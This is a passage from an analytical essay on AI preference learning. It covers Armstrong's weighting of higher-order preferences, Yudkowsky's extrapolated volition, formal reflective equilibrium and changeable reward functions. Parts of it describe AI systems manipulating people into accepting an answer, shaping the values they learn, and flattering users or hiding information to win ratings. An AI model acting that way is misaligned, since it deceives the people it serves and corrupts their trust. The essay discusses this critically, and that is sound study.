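| Beans | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Vegetable stew | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |

Now beans win, although she hasn't changed her mind and doesn't want the stew. Two of the three dinners spare animals, which raises the average and leaves lamb much further below it. Armstrong's AI would scale over all possible outcomes instead of over one evening's menu, so a new dish in the canteen wouldn't have this effect. But somebody has to decide what counts as a separate outcome, as in Ku's proposal. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he hadn't found a scaling method with all the formal properties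 one would want.

Armstrong thinks people's preferences about who they are, such as wanting to be honest, are more fragile than their preferences about the world. If these preferences were simply added up, a big gain in one could make up for the near loss of another. A future that scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.1 for courage would beat one that scores 0.4 for both. He would therefore combine them with a "smooth minimum", which stays close to the lowest score and favours the second future.

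### How a wish changes a weight

The meat-eater also wishes she didn't like meat. In Armstrong's scheme, a higher-order preference raises or lowers the weights of the preferences it is about. Suppose that hers halves the weight of her liking for meat, from 0.6 to 0.3. With just the two original dinners, the totals become:

- Lamb: 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.1
- Beans: 0.3 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.1

The order has flipped, so the AI will cook beans. But if her wish is weaker and reduces the weight on her liking for meat by only a quarter, to 0.45, the AI will still cook lamb. With these numbers, the wish has to remove more than a third of the weight to change what the AI cooks.

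Armstrong intends strong lower-order preferences to be able to outweigh weak higher-order ones. He writes that a vague desire to follow some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. In an older post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he had assumed that higher-order preferences override all lower ones, because he didn't see how to weigh one kind against the other. On that assumption, even the faintest wish not to like lamb would have overridden a liking for it. The later version avoids the result that Franklin and colleagues warned about.

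This scheme also stops the regress of authority, since a preference no longer needs a higher-order preference to endorse it before it counts. Its influence depends on how strongly the person holds it and how her other preferences affect it. Watson would reply that the strength of a preference doesn't give it authority. A fierce craving starts with a large weight and keeps it unless the person has other preferences strong enough to counter it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict probably does, but an addict who has given up hoping to change may not.

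Halving the weight doesn't change how much the meat-eater likes lamb. The scheme therefore requires her to have a revision criterion, but doesn't depend on whether that criterion ever changes her tastes. The AI responds to her wish to stop liking lamb by giving that liking less weight, which may not be what she wants. A person might want to lose a taste and still want dinners that suit it for as long as she has it.

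### Preferences about the method

People can also have preferences about how an AI should combine their preferences. A philosopher might want higher-order preferences or simple principles to count for more. Many people want their long-term aims to outweigh passing desires. By default, Armstrong's procedure counts both the wish to be thin and the wish for a piece of cake. If the person also prefers to put the long term first, the wish to be thin gets more weight relative to the wish for cake.

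The AI would first combine the highest-level preferences about method in the default way, then use the result to decide how to combine the next level down, and continue until it reached the preferences about lamb and beans. The designer has to supply the default, because the AI must combine a person's preferences about method before it can use them to choose a method. Armstrong compares this to designing a racing car, where he would supply four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and expect the AI to change much of the rest.

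More than two levels of preference can be useful. *Learning (meta-)preferences* describes someone who wants her choices not to depend on options she turns down. At dinner she takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy, which breaks her rule, because she would choose differently if the largest slice weren't there. She can have a third-order preference for putting manners before the rule.

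### Standards that apply to themselves

To work from the top down, the AI needs an order in which each preference refers only to those below it. Many ordinary standards don't fit such an order. For example, "Simple standards should count for more" is itself a simple standard, so it applies to itself.

Let *w* be the weight of a standard, between 0 and 1, and let *g*(*w*) be the weight it should have according to the whole set of preferences when its present weight is *w*. A stable weight is a fixed point, where *g*(*w*) = *w*. For the standard about simplicity, we can illustrate the problem with

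*g*(*w*) = 3*w*² − 2*w*³.

Suppose the standard starts with a weight of 0.6. It boosts simple standards, including itself, so its weight rises to about 0.65, then 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90, and approaches 1. If it starts at 0.4, the boost is too small to maintain its weight, which falls to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10 and approaches 0. A weight of exactly 0.5 would stay there, but any small change would send it towards 0 or 1. The weight therefore has three fixed points (0, 0.5 and 1), and two people who started with nearly the same attitude to simplicity, but on opposite sides of 0.5, would end up at opposite extremes.

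Other standards undermine themselves. Armstrong's example is "I want complexity in my values", which is itself a simple thing to want. In the clearest case, a standard sets its own weight to 1 if that weight is below one half, and to 0 otherwise. A starting weight of 0.2 becomes 1, then 0, then 1 again. There is no fixed point, because the rule only produces 0 and 1, and it changes each into the other.

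The meat-eater could easily hold something similar. Perhaps she wants to halve the weight of her liking for meat if it determines what she eats, but sees no reason to discount it otherwise. With the full weight of 0.6, she chooses lamb, so she halves the weight. With a weight of 0.3, she chooses beans, so she restores the full weight and chooses lamb again.

### What continuity guarantees

A gradual rule avoids the jumps. If the self-undermining standard instead follows *g*(*w*) = 1 − *w*, it gives itself less weight the more it has, and there is a fixed point at one half. Any continuous *g* that keeps the weight between 0 and 1 has at least one fixed point, because *g*(*w*) − *w* can't be negative at *w* = 0 or positive at *w* = 1, and so must be zero at some weight in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for many weights that all affect one another.

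The theorem allows more than one fixed point, and the rule about simplicity, which is continuous, has three. If a standard's rule always returns the weight the standard already has, every weight is stable. The theorem also doesn't show how to reach a fixed point. If we apply 1 − *w* repeatedly from 0.2, the weight alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, but if we average the old weight with the new one, we reach the fixed point of one half in a single step.

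A fixed point can also defeat the purpose of the rule. Suppose the meat-eater discounts her liking for meat by an amount that grows gradually with lamb's lead and is zero when lamb isn't ahead. The weight on her liking can't settle at 0.4 or below, because the discount would be zero there and the weight would return to 0.6. Any stable weight is therefore above 0.4, where lamb is still slightly ahead, so the AI cooks lamb every night.

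We can guarantee a single answer by requiring the preferences to affect one another only weakly. If changing the weights by some amount always changes the result by at most half that amount, there is exactly one fixed point, and repeating the calculation leads to it from any starting weights. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, prefers a similar scheme, in which higher-order preferences correct the lower ones and the corrections quickly become small. But if a person has a strong conviction about her other convictions, her preferences may affect one another too strongly to meet the condition.

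Armstrong's solution in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* is blunter. No value may endorse or oppose itself. When values affect one another in a circle, the AI considers every possible order of them. In each order, a value's weight can be changed only by the values before it and can't fall below zero. The AI then averages the results.

Suppose the meat-eater wants to follow her conscience, with a weight of 0.6, and her family's traditions, with a weight of 0.4. Each wish lowers the other's weight by half its own.

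| Method | Conscience | Tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Conscience first | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Tradition first | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Armstrong's average | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fixed point | 0.53 | 0.13 |

His method always returns an answer because each calculation ends. But the answer isn't stable, because if her conscience has a weight of 0.50, tradition should have a weight of 0.15, not 0.25. In the discussion, a reader proposed separate levels of values, with each level judging only the one below. The answer would be the result as the number of levels grows without limit. The reader acknowledged that this result might alternate between two answers forever.

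Armstrong wants a result that is "adequate" rather than elegant, and he accepts some arbitrariness. In the interview, he said that a slightly different balance of preferences could lead to a very different future, but that this future should be about equally good. That is plausible when the choice is between two pleasant things. But to someone who believes that killing animals is a grave wrong, a small change that leads people to eat lamb again matters a great deal.

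### Refusing the machine's answer

The self-reference that worries Armstrong most in practice comes from people's common tendency to reject what they are told they prefer. An AI tells the meat-eater, "This is what you really prefer," and she says that it isn't, though she might have agreed with every item on the list if she had written it herself. If the AI revises its answer to address her complaint, she can reject the new version on the same grounds. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the best way of combining someone's preferences is always "the one that wasn't used". He calls this kind of self-reference an informal Gödel statement, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed a mathematical sentence about its own unprovability.

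The objection makes no difference if the meat-eater would dislike every answer equally because it came from a machine, since the dislike lowers them all by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. If she would object less to some answers, or to some ways of reaching them, the AI can take that into account like any other preference. Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing the utility function, so that the result feels more like their own.

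He also made a more troubling suggestion, that an AI whose answer was clearly safe might subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and have more reason to rebel. The manipulation might well work, though, since people in the Swedish experiments defended political opinions that the experimenters had secretly given them. If it did, the person's acceptance would no longer be evidence that the AI had her preferences right.

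### What doesn't fit the format

Some things people care about are hard to express as comparisons along one dimension. Armstrong mentions the fear of a future that looks wonderful in every respect we can check but is terrible in some way we can't. A person may only half understand such a worry, and translating it into a weighted preference could lose the part she does understand. Armstrong would keep a few such considerations outside the sum and use them to check the result.

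Other people object to the sum itself. Some utilitarians, for instance, would much rather an AI follow their theory completely than give it 99.99% of the weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

Armstrong replies to such doubts that utility functions can represent almost anything, including preferences that depend on the order in which things come up. That is true, but it means the term "utility function" rules out very little. The substance of his proposal is in the choice of questions, scales and weights.

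### Values fixed at one time

Armstrong's utility function describes what a person prefers at a given moment, or over a short period around it. He keeps the period short partly because an AI that kept learning for years could influence the values it was supposed to learn, though he thinks designers could allow longer periods by removing its incentive to do so. He also expects people's values to become stable anyway once they can alter their own minds, but the values they end up with may depend on accidents. Someone who would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry for maple and maple for mousse will keep trading until she notices the cycle, and where she stops depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong would rather combine preferences carefully at the start than leave the result to such accidents.

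The result for the meat-eater depends heavily on when the AI fixes her values. If it fixes them when she is thirty, it will still be protecting sheep from her when she keeps them at fifty. The earlier version of Armstrong's method tried to allow for such changes by predicting how strongly a person would hold each value in futures where she developed naturally, and averaging the results. But if the meat-eater is equally likely to end up objecting to slaughter completely or not at all, the average gives her objection half its weight, which would suit her in neither case. Armstrong pointed out this problem himself.

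Higher-order preferences can allow for some change in advance. In *Conditional meta-preferences*, Armstrong notes that many of them are conditional, such as wanting to abandon a cause if it leads to disasters. The meat-eater might want to stop objecting to slaughter if she learned that it needn't be painful. But Armstrong accepts such conditions only if a short piece of information could meet them. Otherwise, someone who wanted to believe any long theory that sounded convincing could be manipulated by whoever got to talk to her. This restriction also excludes what the meat-eater might learn from years on a farm.

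He lists other kinds of growth his approach can allow. People can learn facts and skills, and take on roles that change how they behave. A group's shared values can shift towards fairness without any member's own preferences changing. He considered having an AI make people gradually less selfish on a schedule, but felt this was a cheat because they would already know where they were going. Another possibility is to let values change within set limits and accept some inefficiency. He told the interviewer that this still left "a large hole", because he couldn't say how continued improvement differs from random drift in values.

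### Bad standards and good philosophers

Wei Dai, who has written about the philosophical problems of AI alignment, objected that many people have terrible higher-order preferences. A man might want to feel less sympathy for foreigners, and Armstrong's AI would help him by giving his sympathy less weight. People with different standards would also arrive at different values, which can't all be right if some moral views are objectively correct. Dai worried that people with the correct values could then control only a small fraction of the universe's resources.

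Armstrong answered that in such cases he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences than to the higher-order ones, and that he was working on standards that people hold confidently out of ignorance. This might save the man's sympathy. But to decide when to apply this weighting, somebody has to judge that the man's standard is bad. His own preferences may not supply that judgement, so it would have to come from Armstrong or another designer. Armstrong accepts elsewhere that his method will correct preferences based on false beliefs but won't improve anyone's character, so that an evil person's utility function will be evil.

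He replied that objective morality was poorly defined and that he found it less coherent the more he worked on it. He would defer to a particular theory of it if someone gave him compelling reasons. People who already think that morality may be objective could have a conditional preference to follow it if it is. The AI would include that preference and give it a large influence if they felt strongly about it, but wouldn't let it override everything else.

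Dai's other objection concerned people with good standards. He said he would be less worried if the AI used the preferences of someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. But if MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, an AI can't apply that standard without knowing how to do philosophy, and Dai doubted that existing machine learning could teach it how. The statement "he wants to hold whatever view good reasoning supports" doesn't specify the procedure that would produce the view.

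Armstrong saw two ways around this. The AI could simulate MacAskill until he thought he had found a good method, or search for a description of the method that he would agree to. Armstrong conceded that his system would more likely produce something MacAskill found understandable but rather ad hoc. He thought that would be adequate, but Dai considered it a risk, since values fixed before anyone understands how to reason about them might stay fixed. Dai would prefer enough international coordination to remove the pressure to settle the question early.

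Dai and Armstrong had a similar exchange about the step that extends small judgements to all outcomes. Dai valued positive conscious experience but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not do this, and moved the problem to the part of his agenda on the meanings of concepts.

### Preferences in whose model?

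Armstrong looks for preferences in the models in people's heads. Steiner thinks preferences exist only relative to a model *of* the person, in this case the AI's. *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* describes them as patterns we use to predict and talk about people, including ourselves, rather than something "written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls".

He gives three things we might mean when we say that a smoker wants to quit:

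- The smoker would take a pill that removed the craving.
- The smoker has certain feelings about quitting and talks about it in certain ways.
- The smoker would try to change an AI's code so that it didn't count smoking as a real preference.

What a person says about her preferences and what she would choose often agree, but they needn't. The meat-eater could sincerely say she wants to lose her taste for lamb and still refuse the pill that would remove it. An AI that goes by what she says would give her liking for meat less weight, while one that goes by her refusal would leave the weight unchanged. Steiner holds that there is no further fact about her "real" higher-order preference that would show which AI is right.

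In his comments on Armstrong's agenda, Steiner argued that once designers have chosen a way of modelling a person and a procedure for extracting values, no actual preferences remain for the AI to check its answer against. He concluded that designers should instead aim to model people as those people want to be modelled. This aim is appealing, but how a person wants to be modelled is another higher-order preference, and an AI needs a model of the person to find it. The same circularity returns, and there may again be several models, each implying that the person wants to be modelled that way. Armstrong suggested a milder version of Steiner's point, that people have no *consistent* preferences, so the AI looks for a good approximation that takes the contradictions into account.

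The model that best predicts a person may not best describe her values. Steiner imagines an AI that thinks about people in whatever terms give the most accurate predictions, and that reports "Charlie wants to emit CO2". He suspects an AI would need a separate vocabulary in which human concepts are simple, even if it then predicted people less well.

Steiner also has a practical worry about higher-order preferences, writing in *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* that people often recommend ways of reasoning about their values that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. He also thinks the agenda has too many parts designed by hand. In image recognition, large models with more computing power did better than earlier systems built from hand-designed features. When the interviewer put a similar point to Armstrong, he replied that researchers can check whether a program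 has recognised an image. Nobody has a correct list of a person's values to compare with the AI's answer, so more data wouldn't show whether the design was too simple.

By 2022 Armstrong was working on a different part of the problem, which is what should happen to a goal when the concepts behind it break down. He discusses it in another podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). When physicists gave up the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, they kept some of the results that had relied on it, but they had to find a new framework and extend those results to it. The meat-eater may have to do something similar if a shop starts to sell lamb grown from a few cells of a living sheep. Her wish to spare animals has a weight of 0.4, but that weight doesn't determine whether eating the new meat counts as sparing them.

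## Would applying a person's own criteria lead to one answer?

The meat-eater may not know what to think of lamb grown from a few cells. She could find out how the company gets the cells, taste the meat and argue about it with friends. Her view afterwards would seem a better guide to her values than her first reaction. Philosophers use the term *idealisation* for defining a person's values as the ones she would have after better information or reflection. It could answer questions that her present preferences leave open. But she might never finish reflecting, or the answer might depend on where she began, and even a settled answer might be one she has no reason to accept.

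### What we would desire to desire

Lewis (1999) proposes in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. The meat-eater already desires not to desire lamb. To find out whether that reflects her values in Lewis's sense, she would have to imagine both the slaughterhouse and the Easter meal as fully and vividly as possible, and see whether she still wanted to stop desiring lamb.

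On this theory she can be wrong about her values, because she may not have imagined them well enough. But her values still depend on how she is disposed to react. Lewis admits that the theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different. The definition also refers to what "we" would value, but two people who imagine the same slaughterhouse equally well may react differently.

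### Extrapolated as we wish

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, wanted a powerful AI to act on idealised wishes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes these as what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B.

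In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky wouldn't count the killing as part of what Fred really wants. Fred's higher-order preferences shape the idealisation here, and Yudkowsky generalises the point by asking that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI should check whether Fred wants a desire to count before working out what his combined desires would lead him to choose.

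Applying Fred's own criteria is circular, because his view about which desires should count might itself change if he knew more. Yudkowsky proposes starting with a rough procedure that is good enough to work out what better procedure people would want, and then switching to that one. He accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard.

He also names three ways an extrapolation can go badly. *Spread* means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable. *Muddle* means that they conflict, as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* means that the result would be hard to explain to the person as she is now. As these increase, the AI should become more reluctant to take positive action based on the extrapolation, though it should still listen to warnings that people will regret something.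 If spread and muddle are too great, it should stop rather than guess.

These are sensible precautions, but Yudkowsky doesn't say how to carry out the extrapolation. He calls that step "something complicated", so we can't tell from his essay whether it would settle on one answer.

### Reflective equilibrium with numbers

Reflective equilibrium, the back-and-forth adjustment of principles and particular judgements, was just as vague until recently. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure that a computer can run. A topic is a fixed list of statements, together with their negations and the logical relations between them. A person's *commitments* are the statements she accepts. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list. She tries to make three scores high:

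- *Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It equals 1 − (*d*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of statements, not counting negations. To get *d*, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each thing the theory implies on which she has no view.
- *Systematicity* rewards a theory that implies a lot from few principles. With *k* principles that imply *m* statements (including themselves), it equals 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*m*)².
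- *Faithfulness* measures how much of her starting point survives. If she has dropped or reversed *r* of her initial commitments, it equals 1 − (*r*/*N*)². New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted average,

*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. She first picks the theory that gives the highest *Z* with her present commitments. Then she picks the commitments that give the highest *Z* with that theory, and she goes on alternating until neither step changes anything.

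### Seven opinions about meat

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the procedure with seven abstract sentences. We can give them some content:

1. It is wrong to kill any animal for food (the *killing principle*).
2. Farming animals is fine if they live well and wrong if they live badly, even if the farmer kills them (the *welfare principle*).
3. It is wrong to shoot a wild deer for venison.
4. It is wrong to kill a well-kept lamb for Easter.
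5. It is wrong to make bacon from pigs that live in misery.
6. It is fine to kill a well-kept old ewe for mutton.
7. It is wrong to keep hens in miserable cages for their eggs.

The killing principle implies the statements about deer, lamb and bacon and contradicts the one about the ewe. The welfare principle implies the statements about bacon, the ewe and the hens and contradicts the one about lamb. Suppose the meat-eater starts with the last five opinions and neither principle. She isn't contradicting herself, but nothing ties the opinions together. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use, 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she might proceed like this:

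| Step | What she does | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts a theory with two principles: the welfare principle, and that shooting deer is wrong | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accepts all that the theory implies, and so stops objecting to killing the lamb | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Takes the deer out of her theory to make it simpler | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
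| 4 | Gives up her opinion about deer, which the theory no longer supports | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

After that, no change to her theory or her commitments would raise the score. But in the first step she could have adopted the killing principle and the statement about hens instead, which have the same score. She would then have objected to killing the lamb and the ewe and had no opinion about caged hens, and her final score would again have been 0.992. The model breaks such ties at random.

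So the woman can end up on either side of the question she cares about most, even with the same starting opinions and the same way of weighing them. Of her five starting opinions, only the one about bacon survives in both cases. If she had also objected to killing the ewe at the start, there would have been no tie, and the killing principle would have won.

### Why it always stops

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the procedure always reaches a fixed point. The meat-eater changes her theory or commitments only when the change raises *Z*, so she can never return to a position she has left. The number of positions is finite (seven statements allow 3⁷ = 2,187 sets of commitments), so she must eventually stop.

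The proof works only if *Z* and the list of statements stay fixed. If she could also revise the weights by her own standards, a change that looked like an improvement could later look like a mistake, and she might keep returning to views she had already given up, as happens with self-undermining standards. Similarly, when the shop starts to sell lamb grown from cells, she has something new to fit in and may no longer be in equilibrium. The proof therefore supports only a temporary equilibrium, which is what philosophers mostly mean by "reflective equilibrium". Some writers on AI use the term for a final state that no further argument would disturb.

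She also sometimes stops before reaching the best position available. Suppose we swap the two larger weights, so that account gets 0.55 and systematicity 0.35. She makes the same first two moves and then stops, with the deer still in her theory and a score of 0.991. Dropping the deer from both her theory and her commitments would raise her score to 0.992. But the procedure changes only her theory or her commitments at each step, and either change alone would lower her score.

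To see how often this happens, Beisbart and colleagues ran the procedure from 500 random starting points with their original weights. In 95% of the runs, it ended at a position with the highest possible score. Of those positions, 75% were *full equilibria*, in which the theory also implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. They then kept the four sets of opinions in their examples and varied the weights at random 500 times. Of these runs, 88% ended at a best-scoring position, and 65% of those were full equilibria. Together, these figures imply that about 71% of the first set of runs and 57% of the second reached a full equilibrium.

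### How often it stops in the same place

Those examples all used one small set of logical relations. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested the model much more widely and compared it with three variants. A summary of the study lists good results for removing inconsistencies, but a rather low share of full equilibria in every version. No version did best in general, because the results depended heavily on the set-up. In some variants, the model's behaviour changes fundamentally across a line in the space of possible weights, so two people with nearly the same weights could be on opposite sides of it.

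Another set of simulations tested convergence directly, using 13,000 randomly generated topics with two random starting points each, for a total of 26,000 cases. At each tie, the program followed every branch. At least one branch ended in a full equilibrium in 13,621 cases (52%). Of those, 10,440 (77%) had only one full equilibrium. In the other 23%, a person who broke ties at random could reach different full equilibria from the same starting point.

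Different starting points led to a single answer less often. For 2,444 of the topics, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same for 648 of those topics (27%). That is still more agreement than one would expect if the procedure merely preserved people's initial differences, and other runs suggested that some positions cannot be equilibria. But these topics are tiny. Serious reflection on a real question may involve more than a hundred statements, which leaves far more room for ties.

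Yudkowsky's proposal needs agreement among billions of people. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model of a community in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The researchers found it surprisingly hard to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even with many restrictions on how members deliberate.

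### Who sets the weights?

The researchers chose the weights in these simulations. For the 26,000 cases, they searched for weights that would produce many full equilibria. That is a reasonable way to study full equilibria, but it gives us no reason to think that anyone reasons with those weights. Even a small shift in the weights can change the result. If we take the original weights and move 0.05 from systematicity to faithfulness, the meat-eater keeps her objection to shooting deer, although nothing in her theory supports it.

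Beisbart and colleagues leave open who should choose the weights. Reflective equilibrium as a method might require particular weights, the weights might depend on the topic, or each person might set her own. Only in the last case would she be revising by her own criteria. Beisbart and colleagues see an advantage in this option, because the method would then cover more of the ways in which people change their minds, with an observer fitting the weights to each case. The drawback they mention is that the method would give little specific advice and might seem arbitrary. Fitting the weights is also a problem for anyone asking whether people follow their own criteria, as is choosing any criterion after the fact. Evidence of a person's weights from before the change would help, but she probably has no precise weights to find. She may know that she cares more about having a simple view than about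 keeping her old opinions, but not whether she cares five times as much.

The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, though the meat-eater presumably cares much more about the lamb than about the deer. Beisbart and colleagues say that one could easily add a weight for each commitment, and this would break many ties. But somebody would have to supply the extra numbers.

### A self who knows everything

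More information might seem to help. If the meat-eater knew everything relevant, perhaps there would be only one conclusion left for her to draw.

The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that the idea of a fully informed self may not make sense. To compare life on the hill farm with life as a vegetarian who has never killed anything, she would have to know how it feels to live each one. But the vegetarian's experience includes not knowing how it feels to kill a sheep, and somebody who has lived both lives can no longer experience that innocence. We could imagine giving her each life in turn and wiping her memory in between, but in the end one person would have to remember all the lives and compare them, and it isn't clear whose point of view she would compare them from.

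According to Murphy (1999), Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that acquiring enough information to assess different ways of life would change a person so much that her new desires would not be binding on the person she is now. This objection would stand even if Sobel were wrong and the informed self were coherent.

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny machines in patterns that no human could understand. This being says that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith could become this being by a process that gives him full information, so on a simple version of idealisation he should accept its judgement. He isn't sure that he should. People deciding whether to put down an old dog don't ask what the dog would want if it knew everything, and it's hard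 to say why that question should matter so much more for a person.

### Which ideal self?

Carlsmith's other worry is that there are many ways to idealise someone and no fact that determines which is right. Suppose a novel turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or bad logic. If idealising an altruist includes having her read it, her ideal version is an egoist. That version would say the book had opened her eyes, while her present self might call it brainwashing. We could check which of them was right if there were an independent truth about what she should value, but idealisation was supposed to supply that truth, so it can't rely on it.

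Requiring full information isn't enough to choose the procedure without consulting her. It leaves open how to weigh simplicity against particular judgements, and how to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake.

One could use the procedure she favours now. That fits the idea of revising by one's own criteria, and it is close to what Yudkowsky asks for. However, she may be undecided between procedures or favour a bad one, such as refusing to listen to anybody who disagrees with her. This approach also lets her opinions about procedure override her other values, which may not be justified. If the procedure she favours required her to stop caring about her family, she could reasonably give up the procedure.

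Asking which procedure a person would favour after idealisation doesn't settle which one to use, because idealising her already requires a procedure, and many procedures would lead her to favour the one used. Someone brainwashed by a sect, for example, will probably recommend the sect's methods. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help either. If ten copies of the meat-eater should think for a thousand years before accepting a conclusion, one can always ask why not require a hundred copies and a million years.

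### When several answers are enough

Defenders of idealisation have a modest reply that seems right as far as it goes. People often lack ordinary facts but have clear deeper aims. Fred wants the diamond, so he would want box B if he knew the diamond was in it, and working that out doesn't take superhuman intelligence.

Critics have said that if value is grounded in a person's own attitudes, there is no good reason to use her idealised attitudes rather than her actual ones. Dale Dorsey replies that theories of this kind do require idealised attitudes, but that both sides have overlooked how many different purposes idealisation can serve. His argument might justify some kind of idealisation, but one would still have to say which kind.

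Another reply is that we don't need a single answer. Yudkowsky says that if there are several self-consistent endpoints, he doesn't mind which we reach, as long as it is a nice place to live. Carlsmith allows that the many ideal versions of a person might agree on a lot. Few of them, for example, would devote their lives to eating bricks. In the example with seven opinions, both endpoints reject bacon from miserable pigs, so the meat-eater can give up that bacon without knowing which endpoint she would reach.

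This works well when the endpoints differ over small things or when she can wait, but less well for the lamb. Killing it is wrong at one endpoint and fine at the other, and at Easter she has to either kill it or spare it. She could toss a coin, or she could be cautious and avoid anything that is wrong at either endpoint, but neither endpoint gives her a way to choose between these methods. "A nice place to live" doesn't settle it either, because by the standard of the killing principle, a world of well-kept sheep and regular slaughter isn't a nice place to live.

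### One answer she could refuse

People who object to idealisation often confuse the complaint that reflection would lead to different answers with the complaint that the person would have no reason to accept those answers. Either can be true when the other is false.

Suppose that everyone who reads Carlsmith's novel becomes the same kind of egoist, whatever they valued before and whatever else they have read. Everyone whose reflection included the novel would then converge on the same values. But an altruist who knew this would have good reason not to read it. The agreement would be evidence of how the book affects people, not of what she ought to value. Better simulations with higher rates of convergence wouldn't answer this objection.

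On the other hand, the meat-eater might accept the seven statements, the weights and the rule for ties as a fair picture of how she wants to make up her mind. She could then stand behind whichever position she reached, even knowing that chance might have led her to the other. People often regard their friendships and careers this way. But she couldn't say that her criteria favoured this position over its rival, and nobody could have predicted it from them.

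Some philosophers therefore suggest that a person should judge her possible ideal selves from her present standpoint, since it is the only one she has. Carlsmith similarly thinks people can learn from what their hypothetical selves would think, but have to decide for themselves how far to defer to each of them. The meat-eater at thirty could trust the woman who has kept sheep for ten years about how sheep live, and still not take her word about whether it is all right to kill them.

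## Can AI systems respect people's criteria for change without a complete theory of them?

Ku, Armstrong and Yudkowsky each wanted a full account of what a person values, but each account left gaps that a designer would have to fill. A program that plans the meat-eater's meals starts to affect her tastes in the first week, so its designers can't wait for a full account. She may come to prefer beans if it suggests good bean recipes, but probably won't if it suggests lamb every Sunday. The designers could still use some of her views about such changes.

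Online systems seem to change people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites two studies of Facebook. In one, researchers altered what 689,003 users saw, which shifted the emotions those users expressed. In the other, researchers randomly assigned people to leave Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those who left followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These results concern moods and opinions, and don't show which changes a user would have approved of.

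*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which people who use a personalised system for a long time gradually come to mistake its objectives for their own wishes. This is a warning rather than a finding, but the process could change the meat-eater's standards as well as her tastes.

### Which Bob keeps the score?

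Designers usually train an AI system with a single, fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change with the person. Their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts: the possible situations, the person's possible states of mind, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation and state of mind, and a reward function for each state of mind.

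Let *s*ₜ be the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ the system's action and θₜ the person's state of mind. If the person's state of mind at each step scores that step, the system tries to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ).

If her initial state of mind scores every step, θ₀ replaces θₜ. The difference can reverse what the system should do. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and gives the first one −100. But it turns him into a believer, and a believer gives each one +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, these are the totals over three steps:

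| Who scores the steps | Conspiracy theories every time | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks are scored roughly by the preferences a user has at each moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chatbots to scoring by the preferences a person has at the end, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

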